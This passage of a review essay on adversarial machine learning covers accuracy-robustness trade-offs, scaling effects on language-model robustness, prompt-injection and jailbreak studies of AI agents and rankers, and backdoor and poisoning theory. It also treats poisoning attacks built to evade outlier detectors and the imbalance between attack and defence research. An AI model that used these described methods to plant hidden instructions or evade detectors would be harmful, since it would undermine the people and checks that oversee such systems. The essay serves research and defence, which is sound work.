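| ViT | Self-supervised, by filling in hidden parts of images | 75.8% to 83.6% | Worse, especially at large budgets |
| ResNet50 | Self-supervised, by matching altered copies of an image | 75.9% to 74.6% | Better |

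In three of the four cases, accuracy and resistance to attack moved in opposite directions. But ViT reached almost the same accuracy when trained in two different ways, one of which made it more resistant and the other less. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how easily a model can be fooled, because the way it was trained also matters.

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness across models disappears when developers train them on attacks. Among Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained models, the two mostly rose together. ResNet50 scored 67.0% on clean images and 34.1% under AutoAttack with a budget of 4 levels, while the largest Swin scored 79.7% and 62.3%. Techniques from ordinary training also helped. Randomly altering the training images, including by blending two pictures and their labels, raised the small Swin model's clean accuracy from 73.9% to 76.4% and its robust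 accuracy from 48.7% to 54.9%.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On The Uncertainty Principle of Neural Networks*, tracked individual networks through training, so neither the design nor the data changed. They measured accuracy on clean images and on images attacked with PGD after one pass through the training data and again after 50.

| Data | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
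| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 45.7% to 63.1% | 12.5% to 2.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 70.4% to 86.9% | 10.7% to 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | GoogLeNet | 67.7% to 86.6% | 10.6% to 0.1% |
| MNIST | Small convolutional network | 97.3% to 98.7% | 41.4% to 53.7% |
| MNIST | ResNet | 98.7% to 99.6% | 90.9% to 98.3% |
| MNIST | YGCNN | 97.4% to 99.2% | 59.8% to 45.7% |

On CIFAR-10, more training made every network more accurate and less robust. However, these networks were not very robust to begin with, given that random guessing among ten classes would score 10%. On MNIST, two of the three networks became both more accurate and more robust.

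Zhang and colleagues argue that the trade-off is built into neural networks. They derive an inequality like Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, with the image in place of a particle's position and the attack in place of its momentum. The inequality limits how narrowly a network's loss can be concentrated over all possible inputs, but they only sketch the argument connecting that limit to accuracy on real pictures. The two MNIST networks that improved on both measures are also hard to reconcile with a trade-off that holds for every network.

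### Changes that nobody chose

More accurate models cope better with the natural variation in photographs that occurs without an attacker. In *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained 12 network designs, several of them also in the 2018 comparison, to name the object in a video frame. When a more accurate model got one frame right, it was more likely to get the neighbouring frames right too. More accurate models also coped better with changes in colour and brightness, but not with added noise.

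Neighbouring video frames look alike to people, but they differ far more than an adversarial image differs from its original. In a sample of frame pairs 66 milliseconds apart, the largest change to any pixel value averaged 213 levels. Of the pairs where the model got the first frame right and the second wrong, less than 0.01% had frames within 16 levels of each other. The two tests cover almost entirely different changes, so a model can become steadier in ordinary use and more fragile under attack.

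*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* found that adversarial training raised most models' accuracy under attack but lowered it under natural changes, such as unusual viewpoints. With ordinary training, ConvNeXt-XL's error rate on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged photographs was about half of ResNet-50's, when both were measured relative to AlexNet's.

### Larger language models

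Developers have improved language models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text, so model size offers a rough test of the same question. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters to classify text, then attacked them by adding a short string of optimised tokens. They counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that a weak model's ordinary mistakes were not counted as successful attacks.

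The effect of model size depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model nearly every time and a 12-billion-parameter model less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no clear difference. Howe and colleagues conclude that larger models are not reliably more robust unless developers train them to resist attacks.

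Adversarial training needed fewer examples on larger models but more computation. When attackers and defenders both doubled their computation, attackers gained at every model size tested, but their advantage shrank as the models grew.

Larger models can be easier to attack when the attack relies on the model's understanding. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that, among small language models, two jailbreaks written as meaningful text succeeded more often on the larger ones. The rank correlations between size and attack success were 0.44 and 0.50. The paper attributes this to larger models being better at following instructions, including the attacker's. Training on more text made models more resistant to simple attacks, such as asking directly, but not to more advanced ones.

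*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) studied attacks on language models that rank search results, in which a document contains instructions to rank it first. The attacks generally succeeded more often against larger models in Google's Gemma-3 family. The pattern was less regular for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and one version of the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time against the smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

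*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) found the opposite trend in a different setting, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt and the attacker tampers with the prompt. Across 21 models, those with more capacity generally tolerated more tampering, and models that scored below 70% on the clean task tolerated almost none. These results are compatible because a capable model can still recognise the task when part of the prompt is corrupted, but can also carry out a hidden instruction that a weaker model would fail to understand.

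Differences between developers can affect how often jailbreaks succeed more than model size does. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), jailbreaks succeeded 62.0% of the time against a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, but 30.8% against a Llama model with 3 billion and 18.4% against one with 8 billion.

Studies of AI agents compare capability more directly. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hid malicious instructions in files, program output and other material that 19 models read while working on long computer tasks. The attacks succeeded between 3.2% and 41.9% of the time, depending on the model. Models that scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation was only −0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in success rates.

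*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also found only a weak link between a model's capability and how often attacks on it succeeded, in a public competition with 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the more capable models. Neither study isolates the effect of capability, because developers also give their models different safety training.

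### Four theories of the link

Some theorists argue that ordinary training teaches a network to use features that predict the label well, even though a small change to the input can reverse them. For example, an input might have one strong feature that matches the correct label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

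One weak feature is almost useless, but averaging 10,000 of them reduces the noise to 0.01, so the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is right only 95% of the time, so a network trained for accuracy will rely on the average. An attacker who can shift every weak feature by 0.06 moves the average from 0.03 to −0.03 and reverses nearly every answer. The strong feature withstands a shift that small.

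In this model, a classifier with a clean error of δ provably has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 99.9% clean accuracy has at most 1.9%. Of the four theories, this one most directly supports the claim that better clean training makes attacks subtler. But the result assumes that no robust feature is accurate enough by itself. If one were always right, a network could be perfectly accurate and robust.

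The theory correctly predicts that adversarial training will usually lower clean accuracy and that attacks will often transfer between networks trained on the same data. It also predicts that robust networks will rely on different features from ordinary ones, and Liu and colleagues found some support for this. Their adversarially trained ResNet50 scored higher than the ordinary one on artworks and cartoons (40.3% to 35.4%) but lower on objects with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints (9.1% to 17.9%). The ViT model that gained both accuracy and robustness is harder to explain, unless the extra images taught it better features that were also robust.

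The second theory relies on the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. Suppose an input consists of n bits, each independent of the others, and the classifier is wrong on a share μ of all inputs. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues use an inequality due to the mathematician Michel Talagrand to show how many inputs are close to an error:

share of inputs within b bit flips of an error ≥ 1 − e^(−b²/n) / μ

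If n is 10,000 and the classifier is wrong 1% of the time, at least 99% of inputs are within 304 flips of an error. The number of flips needed grows with the square root of n, so it becomes a smaller share of the input as n increases.

Better accuracy barely changes this guarantee. If the error falls from 1% to 0.1%, the number of flips rises from 304 to 340. The theory explains why very accurate classifiers can remain fragile, but it gives no reason to expect them to become more fragile as they improve. It also assumes that bits are independent, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually alike. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to such data.

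Real networks do have errors that are both rare and close to ordinary pictures. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) found adversarial changes of less than 0.1 per pixel value for 93.3% of ImageNet pictures with a ResNet50. It then tried 2,000 random changes, each up to ten times as large in ℓ2 as the adversarial one. At most 2.5% of the pictures were misclassified under any of them. As with a linear classifier, most of a random change does not move the picture toward the boundary. In about 150,000 dimensions, a random change ten times as long as the adversarial one goes only about 1/39 of the way there.

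A third possibility is that robustness takes more data than accuracy does. In one simple model, each class is a round cloud of points in d dimensions, and a single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier. Learning one that also withstands ℓ∞ changes of a fixed size requires a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values.

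The gap depends on the data. If each value is either +1 or −1, a classifier can first round its input, which removes small changes, so it needs no extra examples to resist them. This fits the experience that MNIST, where most pixels are either ink or blank, is easier to defend than photographs.

On this account, clean accuracy improves faster than robustness because it takes less data to learn, and more data should eventually improve robustness too. Robustness did improve when Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained networks on up to 300 million artificial images. If so, better training on clean data would not harm robustness, but it would not be enough to produce it.

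The fourth theory concerns backdoors. A model can learn a backdoor without losing accuracy on clean data only if it has spare capacity, meaning that it can change its answers on unusual inputs while keeping them on ordinary ones. For example, a linear spam filter may have a weight for a word that never occurs in real mail. An attacker who poisons the training data can make that weight strongly negative, so that the filter accepts any spam containing the word, while its accuracy on clean data stays the same.

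This theory assumes that the trigger is rare in clean data and that training fits the poisoned examples. It predicts that larger models will be easier to backdoor. This prediction held in Carlini and Terzis's experiments on image-caption models and in most studies of fine-tuned language models, but the gibberish backdoor needed about the same number of documents at every model size.

Capacity is what matters here, and it often rises with accuracy because developers build larger models to get better results. But capacity and accuracy can have opposite effects. In shared training, when a model fits the honest participants' data better, their updates become more alike, which makes an attacker's update harder to disguise.

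### Tools, defences and research habits

Attacks may also have become subtler for reasons that have little to do with model accuracy. Attackers and developers use the same software, methods for computing gradients and graphics processors. If shared tools were the cause, attacks should have improved even against a model that stayed the same.

Better attacks also made the changes smaller. On Inception-v3, Carlini and Wagner's attack made changes about 3 times smaller than the iterated gradient sign attack did when the target was the least likely label, and about 1.7 times smaller when the target was random. With the attack held constant, Su and colleagues' line predicts changes 3.4 times smaller for NASNet than for AlexNet. The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but better attacks and newer networks seem to have contributed by similar amounts. Cheaper hardware made long searches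 practical, but it can't explain why one attack found smaller changes than another on the same network.

Pressure from defences should make attacks less visible to the particular tests that defenders use. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, give a clear example. They studied a poisoning attack on LASSO, a method that selects the most useful features for a prediction. The original attack looked only for the most damaging training example, which tended to lie so far from the real data that a simple outlier test caught it. They therefore gave the attacker a new objective:

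maximise W(x) − φΛ(x)

W(x) is the damage done by a poisoned example x, Λ(x) measures how unusual it looks, and φ sets how much the attacker cares about being caught. Suppose Λ is the distance to the nearest real data, and one example does 10 units of damage at a distance of 5 while another does 6 units at a distance of 1. If φ is 0, the attacker prefers the first example. If φ is 2, the first scores 10 − 2 × 5 = 0 and the second scores 6 − 2 × 1 = 4, so the attacker accepts less damage to make the example harder to spot.

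Other attacks changed in the same way. Koh and colleagues clustered their poisoned examples to pass outlier tests, and fluent injections got past filters that flagged improbable text. But an attack that evades one test can be easier to notice by another measure. Carlini and Wagner had to make larger changes to the image to fool some of the detectors they tested in 2017, in one case five times larger.

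The third rival explanation is that researchers made small changes because their field rewarded doing so. Early researchers on deep networks competed to find the smallest change that worked, and many later ones adopted the same norms because others had used them. If this convention drove the trend, attacks should be subtle where the rules require it and crude elsewhere. The phishers who cropped and blurred their pages did not try to minimise a norm, and jailbreakers write prompts of any length. By contrast, in most scenarios of the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, an attack succeeded only if the agent's final reply gave no sign of it. Participants produced 8,648 successful attacks under those rules.

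## Why defences have answered one attack at a time

Research habits have shaped defences too. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) sorted about 45 poisoning attacks and more than 70 defences for image classifiers, and recorded which kinds of attack researchers had tried on each defence. The table gives some of their counts. In an "optimised" attack, the attacker computes the poison by working out how it will affect the victim's training, as in the 2012 attack on support vector machines.

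| Kind of poisoning | Defences tested against it |
|---|---|
| Backdoor with a patch as its trigger | about 50 |
| Backdoor with a semantic trigger, such as sunglasses or a smile | 11 |
| Backdoor with a patch trigger and optimised poison | 1 |
| Errors on chosen inputs, with optimised poison | 1 |
| General damage, with optimised poison and correct labels | 0 |

Researchers had tested only about one defence in six against more than one kind of trigger. Some of this concentration is reasonable. The zero in the last row is less worrying because those attacks require altering a large share of the training set, which few attackers could do. The 11 is harder to justify, since anyone can wear sunglasses as a trigger. The counts also cover only what researchers tested, and a defence designed for patches might stop other triggers too.

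Researchers who re-test defences also tend to concentrate on one at a time. Cinà and colleagues list three adaptive attacks on backdoor defences, and all three broke Neural Cleanse, the 2019 method that searches for small triggers. Most of the other defences had faced no adaptive attack.

A defence also tends to fit one attack because of the order in which the two sides move. Gilmer and colleagues explain in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that any attack that ignores the defender's model produces inputs from a fixed distribution. A defender who moves second has a large advantage, because they can collect examples of those inputs and train on them. The 2014 PDF detector that trained on simulated attacks worked this way, and failed when the attacker changed method. A defence designed against an existing attack will therefore usually get good results until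 an attacker examines it.

### Counting the papers

Fewer researchers may also be working on defences than on attacks. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, took 16 systematisation papers, which are surveys that organise the research on a topic, and labelled the works they cite as attacks or defences. Each label was based on the work's main contribution, judged from its title and the survey's description of it, or from its abstract if those were unclear. Zhang left out benchmarks, other surveys and works with no dominant contribution, and counted each remaining work once. The third row below is the total minus the first two rows.

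| Where the work appeared | Attacks | Defences | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |
| Preprints and other venues | 123 | 131 | 0.94 |
| All | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |

The ratio of attacks to defences varies widely within the groups. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, defences slightly outnumbered attacks, while the main computer vision conferences, which are also in the AI group, had between 4.6 and 17 attacks per defence.

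The overall ratio of attacks to defences depends heavily on which surveys are counted. One survey, about black-box attacks, cites 172 attacks and 5 defences. Another, about certified robustness, cites 19 attacks and 162 defences. All 16 surveys together, counting duplicates, cite 1.40 attacks per defence. Leaving out the black-box survey lowers the ratio to 1.10, and leaving out the certified-robustness survey raises it to 1.92. Zhang could calculate the ratio for 15 of a further 21 surveys, where it averaged 2.15 and ranged from 0.3 to 5.1.

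Some labels are debatable too. Zhang counts tools that hide faces from facial recognition as attacks, although people use them for protection. The sample also includes privacy research, such as attacks that reveal whether a person's data were in a training set.

Attacks began to outnumber defences around 2016, and the gap was widest in 2021. It seems to narrow after 2022, but Zhang warns against drawing conclusions from this, because surveys take years to write and publish and so cite few recent works of either kind.

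Counting papers directly avoids the problems with citations. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) read all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 72% focused on attacks, or about 2.6 attack papers for every defence paper. The imbalance at security conferences is therefore fairly certain, but the evidence for the field as a whole is much weaker.

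The imbalance can't explain why defences are so narrow. Fifty defences against patch triggers are plenty, and fifty more would not change the other rows of the first table.

### Why attacks are easier to publish

An attack paper needs only a single model under favourable conditions to prove that a failure exists, while a defence paper implies that attacks of some kind will fail in general. Zhang gives the example of attacks that reconstruct private training data from the gradients a participant shares. These attacks work best when the gradient comes from a single training example, but a defence has to work in more realistic settings as well.

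This difference gives designers a reason to test against few attacks. Suppose a defence has a 90% chance of surviving each of ten unrelated attacks. Its chance of surviving all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A designer is therefore much more likely to have a success to report after testing against one attack than after testing against all ten.

New results also come more easily to attackers, because every new model is a new target and showing that an old technique works on it may be enough for a paper. Zhang adds that defences can interfere with one another, so a method that improves robustness may weaken privacy. A designer who wants to cover several threats has to measure these side effects, which takes more work and makes the results look worse.

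Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, blame reviewers for part of the problem. So many defences have failed that reviewers now suspect each new one was inadequately tested, even when they have found no flaw. Designers can rarely run enough new experiments during the short review period to satisfy them, so the paper is likely to be rejected. Even if it is published, someone may still break the defence.

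Eykholt and colleagues say reviewers are less strict with attacks. They examine a 2023 paper about a hospital employee who wants to look at a patient's records without setting off a detector of unusual access. The attack assumes that the employee has full access to the detector, and it also needs the hospital's access logs. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that even the version with partial knowledge requires about 24,700 log entries from a single week. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know only about 140 of them. Anyone who could get the rest probably works in the IT department and could bypass the detector.

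The reviewers' suspicion of defences has some basis, since most designers test their own work, and the re-evaluations of 2018, 2020 and 2025 broke nearly every defence they covered. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI alignment researchers, Carlini demonstrates the failure of a defence from one of the top security conferences. The defended classifier scored 92% on clean images. When he ran the designers' own attack on a subset of the images, accuracy rose to 100%, and the designers should have realised from this that the attack was pushing the images the wrong way. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

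Benchmarks narrow the work further because they define the attacker in advance. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues read, 89% considered only deep learning and 63% used images, while just 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where criminals are already active. Eykholt and colleagues found that all 31 evasion defences in a popular software library either filtered the model's inputs or changed the model, and that none monitored who was using the model.

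These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly anecdotal. Zhang infers them from the counts and from remarks in the surveys, without comparing conferences' acceptance rates for attack and defence papers. Zhang also doesn't propose a specific change to the incentives.

### Does the field need more attacks first?

Zhang also considers objections to the paper's conclusion. A young field may need to learn how its systems fail before it can protect them, and defences built too early may be weak or misleading. Attack research can also reduce alarm, as when one of the 16 surveys found that some attacks on shared gradients are less dangerous than earlier papers had suggested.

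Zhang replies that researchers have studied adversarial examples and several privacy attacks for years, so those areas are no longer at an early stage. If exploration explained the imbalance, the gap should also have narrowed as the field grew, but it widened until 2021. This reply is more convincing for image classifiers than for language models, where new attacks have appeared since 2023.

Another objection is that good defences exist but organisations don't use them. A defence may slow a system down, make it less accurate or require new hardware, and more papers won't fix these problems. Companies also have little reason to publish the defences they do use, so a count of papers may miss many of them. Zhang accepts much of this, but argues that private defences don't help anyone else learn what works.

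### What real attackers do

Published attacks have grown more sophisticated since 2004, but there is little sign that criminals have kept up. In the study of a commercial phishing detector, Apruzzese and colleagues recorded the tactics that the 100 evasive pages used. Some pages used more than one.

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
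| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "Log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to stop software from reading the text in an image. But the study covered only pages that the detector was uncertain about, so it would have missed a good gradient attack, which would make the detector confident that a page was harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can tell for certain from a finished page how the attacker made it.

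Simple attacks make economic sense. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in 2022 that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common, not optimising an adversarial example. Because many simpler attacks already got past detectors, he saw no reason to prioritise adversarial examples.

Skilled attackers don't necessarily use gradients either. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but fooled seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners had planned to build copies of the detectors, but that takes many queries and the rules rewarded using few, so they carefully changed the pages' code by hand instead. They needed only 320 queries, but the work took two people 42 days. The third-place team, a single person, used 608 queries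 and finished on day 12. Researchers often judge the effort an attack takes by its number of queries, which would be misleading here.

Real systems also have more parts than the models in most papers. Facebook's defence against spam has four layers:

1. It looks for signs that a program, rather than a person, is acting.
2. It checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
3. It looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting very quickly.
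4. It classifies the content itself.

The image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack are in the last layer. An attacker who sends thousands of test images may not get past the first layer, and usually can't tell which layer blocked the images.

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning." The next table lists better-documented cases described by Cinà and colleagues and by Eykholt and colleagues.

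| Target | Who | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chatbot Tay, 2016 | Twitter users | Sent it offensive messages, which it learned to imitate |
| Google image search | Extremists | Submitted pictures of wheeled ovens labelled as Jewish baby strollers |
| Chinese tax system, 2018 | Two fraudsters | Made deepfakes from photographs and fed them to a face-recognition app through a modified phone |
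| Clearview AI, a face-recognition company | Security researchers | Found source code and passwords on a badly configured server |
| Proofpoint's email filter | Security researchers | Collected the scores it left in email headers, trained a copy and designed evasive emails on the copy |
| Kaspersky's malware detector | Kaspersky's own researchers | Queried it to label files, trained a copy and attacked the copy |

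Only the researchers trained a copy of the target and attacked that. The others used access that the system gave everyone, or tricks outside the model. However, such a list can't include attacks that nobody noticed, and all these cases are older than the AI agents that now read email and browse the web.

Attackers have even less reason to compute gradients when the target is a language model. *Position* observes that the best jailbreaks often come from human experts, and that many prompt injections are simple handwritten instructions. Public evidence about recent incidents is hard to interpret, as the dispute over the claimed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 showed. Berlin's argument about cost may not hold for long, because automated tools, such as the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak generator, make it cheaper to produce many different attacks.

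### What practitioners worry about

Most people who build these systems have given such attacks little attention. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise several studies:

- In 2020, Kumar and colleagues questioned 28 companies. Most didn't know how to respond to an attack on a model, and poisoning worried them most.
- In 2021, many developers told Boenisch and colleagues that they had never thought about securing their models.
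- The same year, Sun and colleagues found that 41% of the mobile apps they studied that used machine learning didn't protect their models at all.
- In 2022, Grosse and colleagues asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures, and the general response was "Why do so?"

A newer study adds little about how opinion has changed. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, including some they recruited at a conference in 2023. Those educated in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning (p = 0.017), while an education in machine learning made no clear difference (p = 0.101). With six such comparisons and only 12 people, the result for security could easily be due to chance.

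Low concern helps explain why companies haven't pressed researchers for broader defences. It doesn't prove that the risk is low, since people who have never considered an attack may not notice one.

### Unrealistic rules and stalled defences

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues complained that defenders were preparing for an attacker who didn't exist. They sorted attackers by what they can submit, and argued that anyone who claims to improve security should name at least one realistic case that fits the rules they assume for the attacker.

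| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody can detect | No compelling case found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Anything that doesn't look or sound suspicious | A television advert with a hidden command for a voice assistant |
| Anything that contains the required content | Malware that still has to work |
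| Anything at all | A command to a voice assistant when nobody is listening |

In the boxing example, the streamer has to get past software that recognises the broadcast. The viewers want the stream to succeed and will put up with heavy cropping or a film of a television screen. A classifier that resists changes of 8 brightness levels per pixel would do nothing to stop such a stream. Yet most of the defence papers that Gilmer and colleagues criticised used the rules in the first row or similar ones.

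By 2024, Eykholt and colleagues thought defence research had stalled. They wrote that a decade of work had produced little against evasion beyond adversarial training. They blamed rules that give the attacker unlimited attempts and don't let the defender respond. In most of their documented cases, the attacker first had to query the system many times, and the system's owner could have noticed the queries.

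To show how visible this is, they attacked a small CIFAR-10 classifier and added Blacklight, a detector that looks for inputs closely resembling recent ones. Each figure comes from 100 PGD attacks.

| Training | Average queries to succeed, without detector | Attacks caught, with detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.7 | 59 |
| Adversarial | 20.8 | 93 |

Adversarial training slowed the attack, which gave the detector more chances to catch it. The two defences, neither of them new, therefore worked better together. But an attacker can avoid detection almost every time by sending enough harmless images between the suspicious ones, though this takes many more queries. An attacker with several accounts can also spread the queries among them. The experiment also assumes that the attacker runs the attack on the defender's system, but PGD needs the model's parameters, and anyone who has those can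 run it on a private copy.

### Are the problems getting harder?

The move to language models has not resolved these arguments. In a 2025 workshop paper, Rando and colleagues argued that security problems had become harder to define, solve and evaluate. The 2026 version, at the machine learning conference ICML, makes nearly the same case under a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

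The problem is hard to define, and not only because "harmful" is vague. A chatbot should refuse to explain how to build a bomb whatever the prompt, so the attacker's text has no natural limit like the one researchers set on changes to an image. Without a limit, researchers also have no clear statement to prove when they try to certify a defence.

Defences are hard to evaluate because companies update their models without saying so, and a result from one month may not hold the next. A defence that makes a model refuse everything is safe but useless, so researchers also have to measure helpfulness across a huge range of tasks. *Position* adds that proper experiments on backdoors in leading models are too expensive, because they require training a clean model for comparison. Souly and colleagues' 250-document study shows that such experiments are possible at a smaller scale.

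Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding go back to narrow, precisely stated problems, such as jailbreaks in which the attacker may add only a fixed-length prefix. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) similarly proposes splitting the subject into simpler robustness problems, with less ambiguity about what counts as a good answer.

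This is compatible with Gilmer and colleagues' objection to artificial rules, which was aimed at papers that presented an artificial problem as a security threat. Both groups want researchers to say which kind of work they are doing. Working on narrow problems still risks the imbalance shown in the first table, where one problem has fifty answers and another has none.

Carlini gives alignment researchers a more pessimistic warning in his talk. They want models to behave well even in the worst case, which resembles the problem his own field has failed to solve. Researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples, and he thinks they have made very limited progress. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, for example, had levelled off. He advises alignment researchers to choose a problem they can solve without also solving adversarial examples.

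After the talk, Adam Gleave asked whether text might be easier to defend than images, given that there are far fewer possible inputs. Carlini agreed that it might be, but said nobody would be able to tell. He could test an image defence in two days and didn't think anyone knew how to do the same for a language model. The 2025 re-evaluation of 12 language-model defences suggests he was partly wrong, since a determined team did break them, although it needed human attackers as well as algorithms.

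The fullest published disagreement with *Position* is in the paper itself, which sets out four opposing views and answers each:

| Opposing view | Reply in *Position* |
|---|---|
| The problems look harder because researchers now study real threats instead of toy ones | Without precise problems, nobody can measure progress |
| Jailbreaks are easier to prevent, because a model should never give certain answers in any context | An attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions |
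| Several imperfect layers may make failure rare enough | Complex, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test |
| Newer models are already harder to attack | They have improved on average, but hardly at all in the worst case |

The last view has gained support since 2025, because one newer system took government experts hours to jailbreak instead of minutes, and FAR.AI's testers found no reliable jailbreak for two leading models. Given these results, "not making any progress" is an overstatement if progress means making attacks take more effort, which is how Apruzzese and colleagues say practical security works. *Position* asks instead whether any attack still succeeds. Much less has changed by that standard, since the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested up to December 2025.
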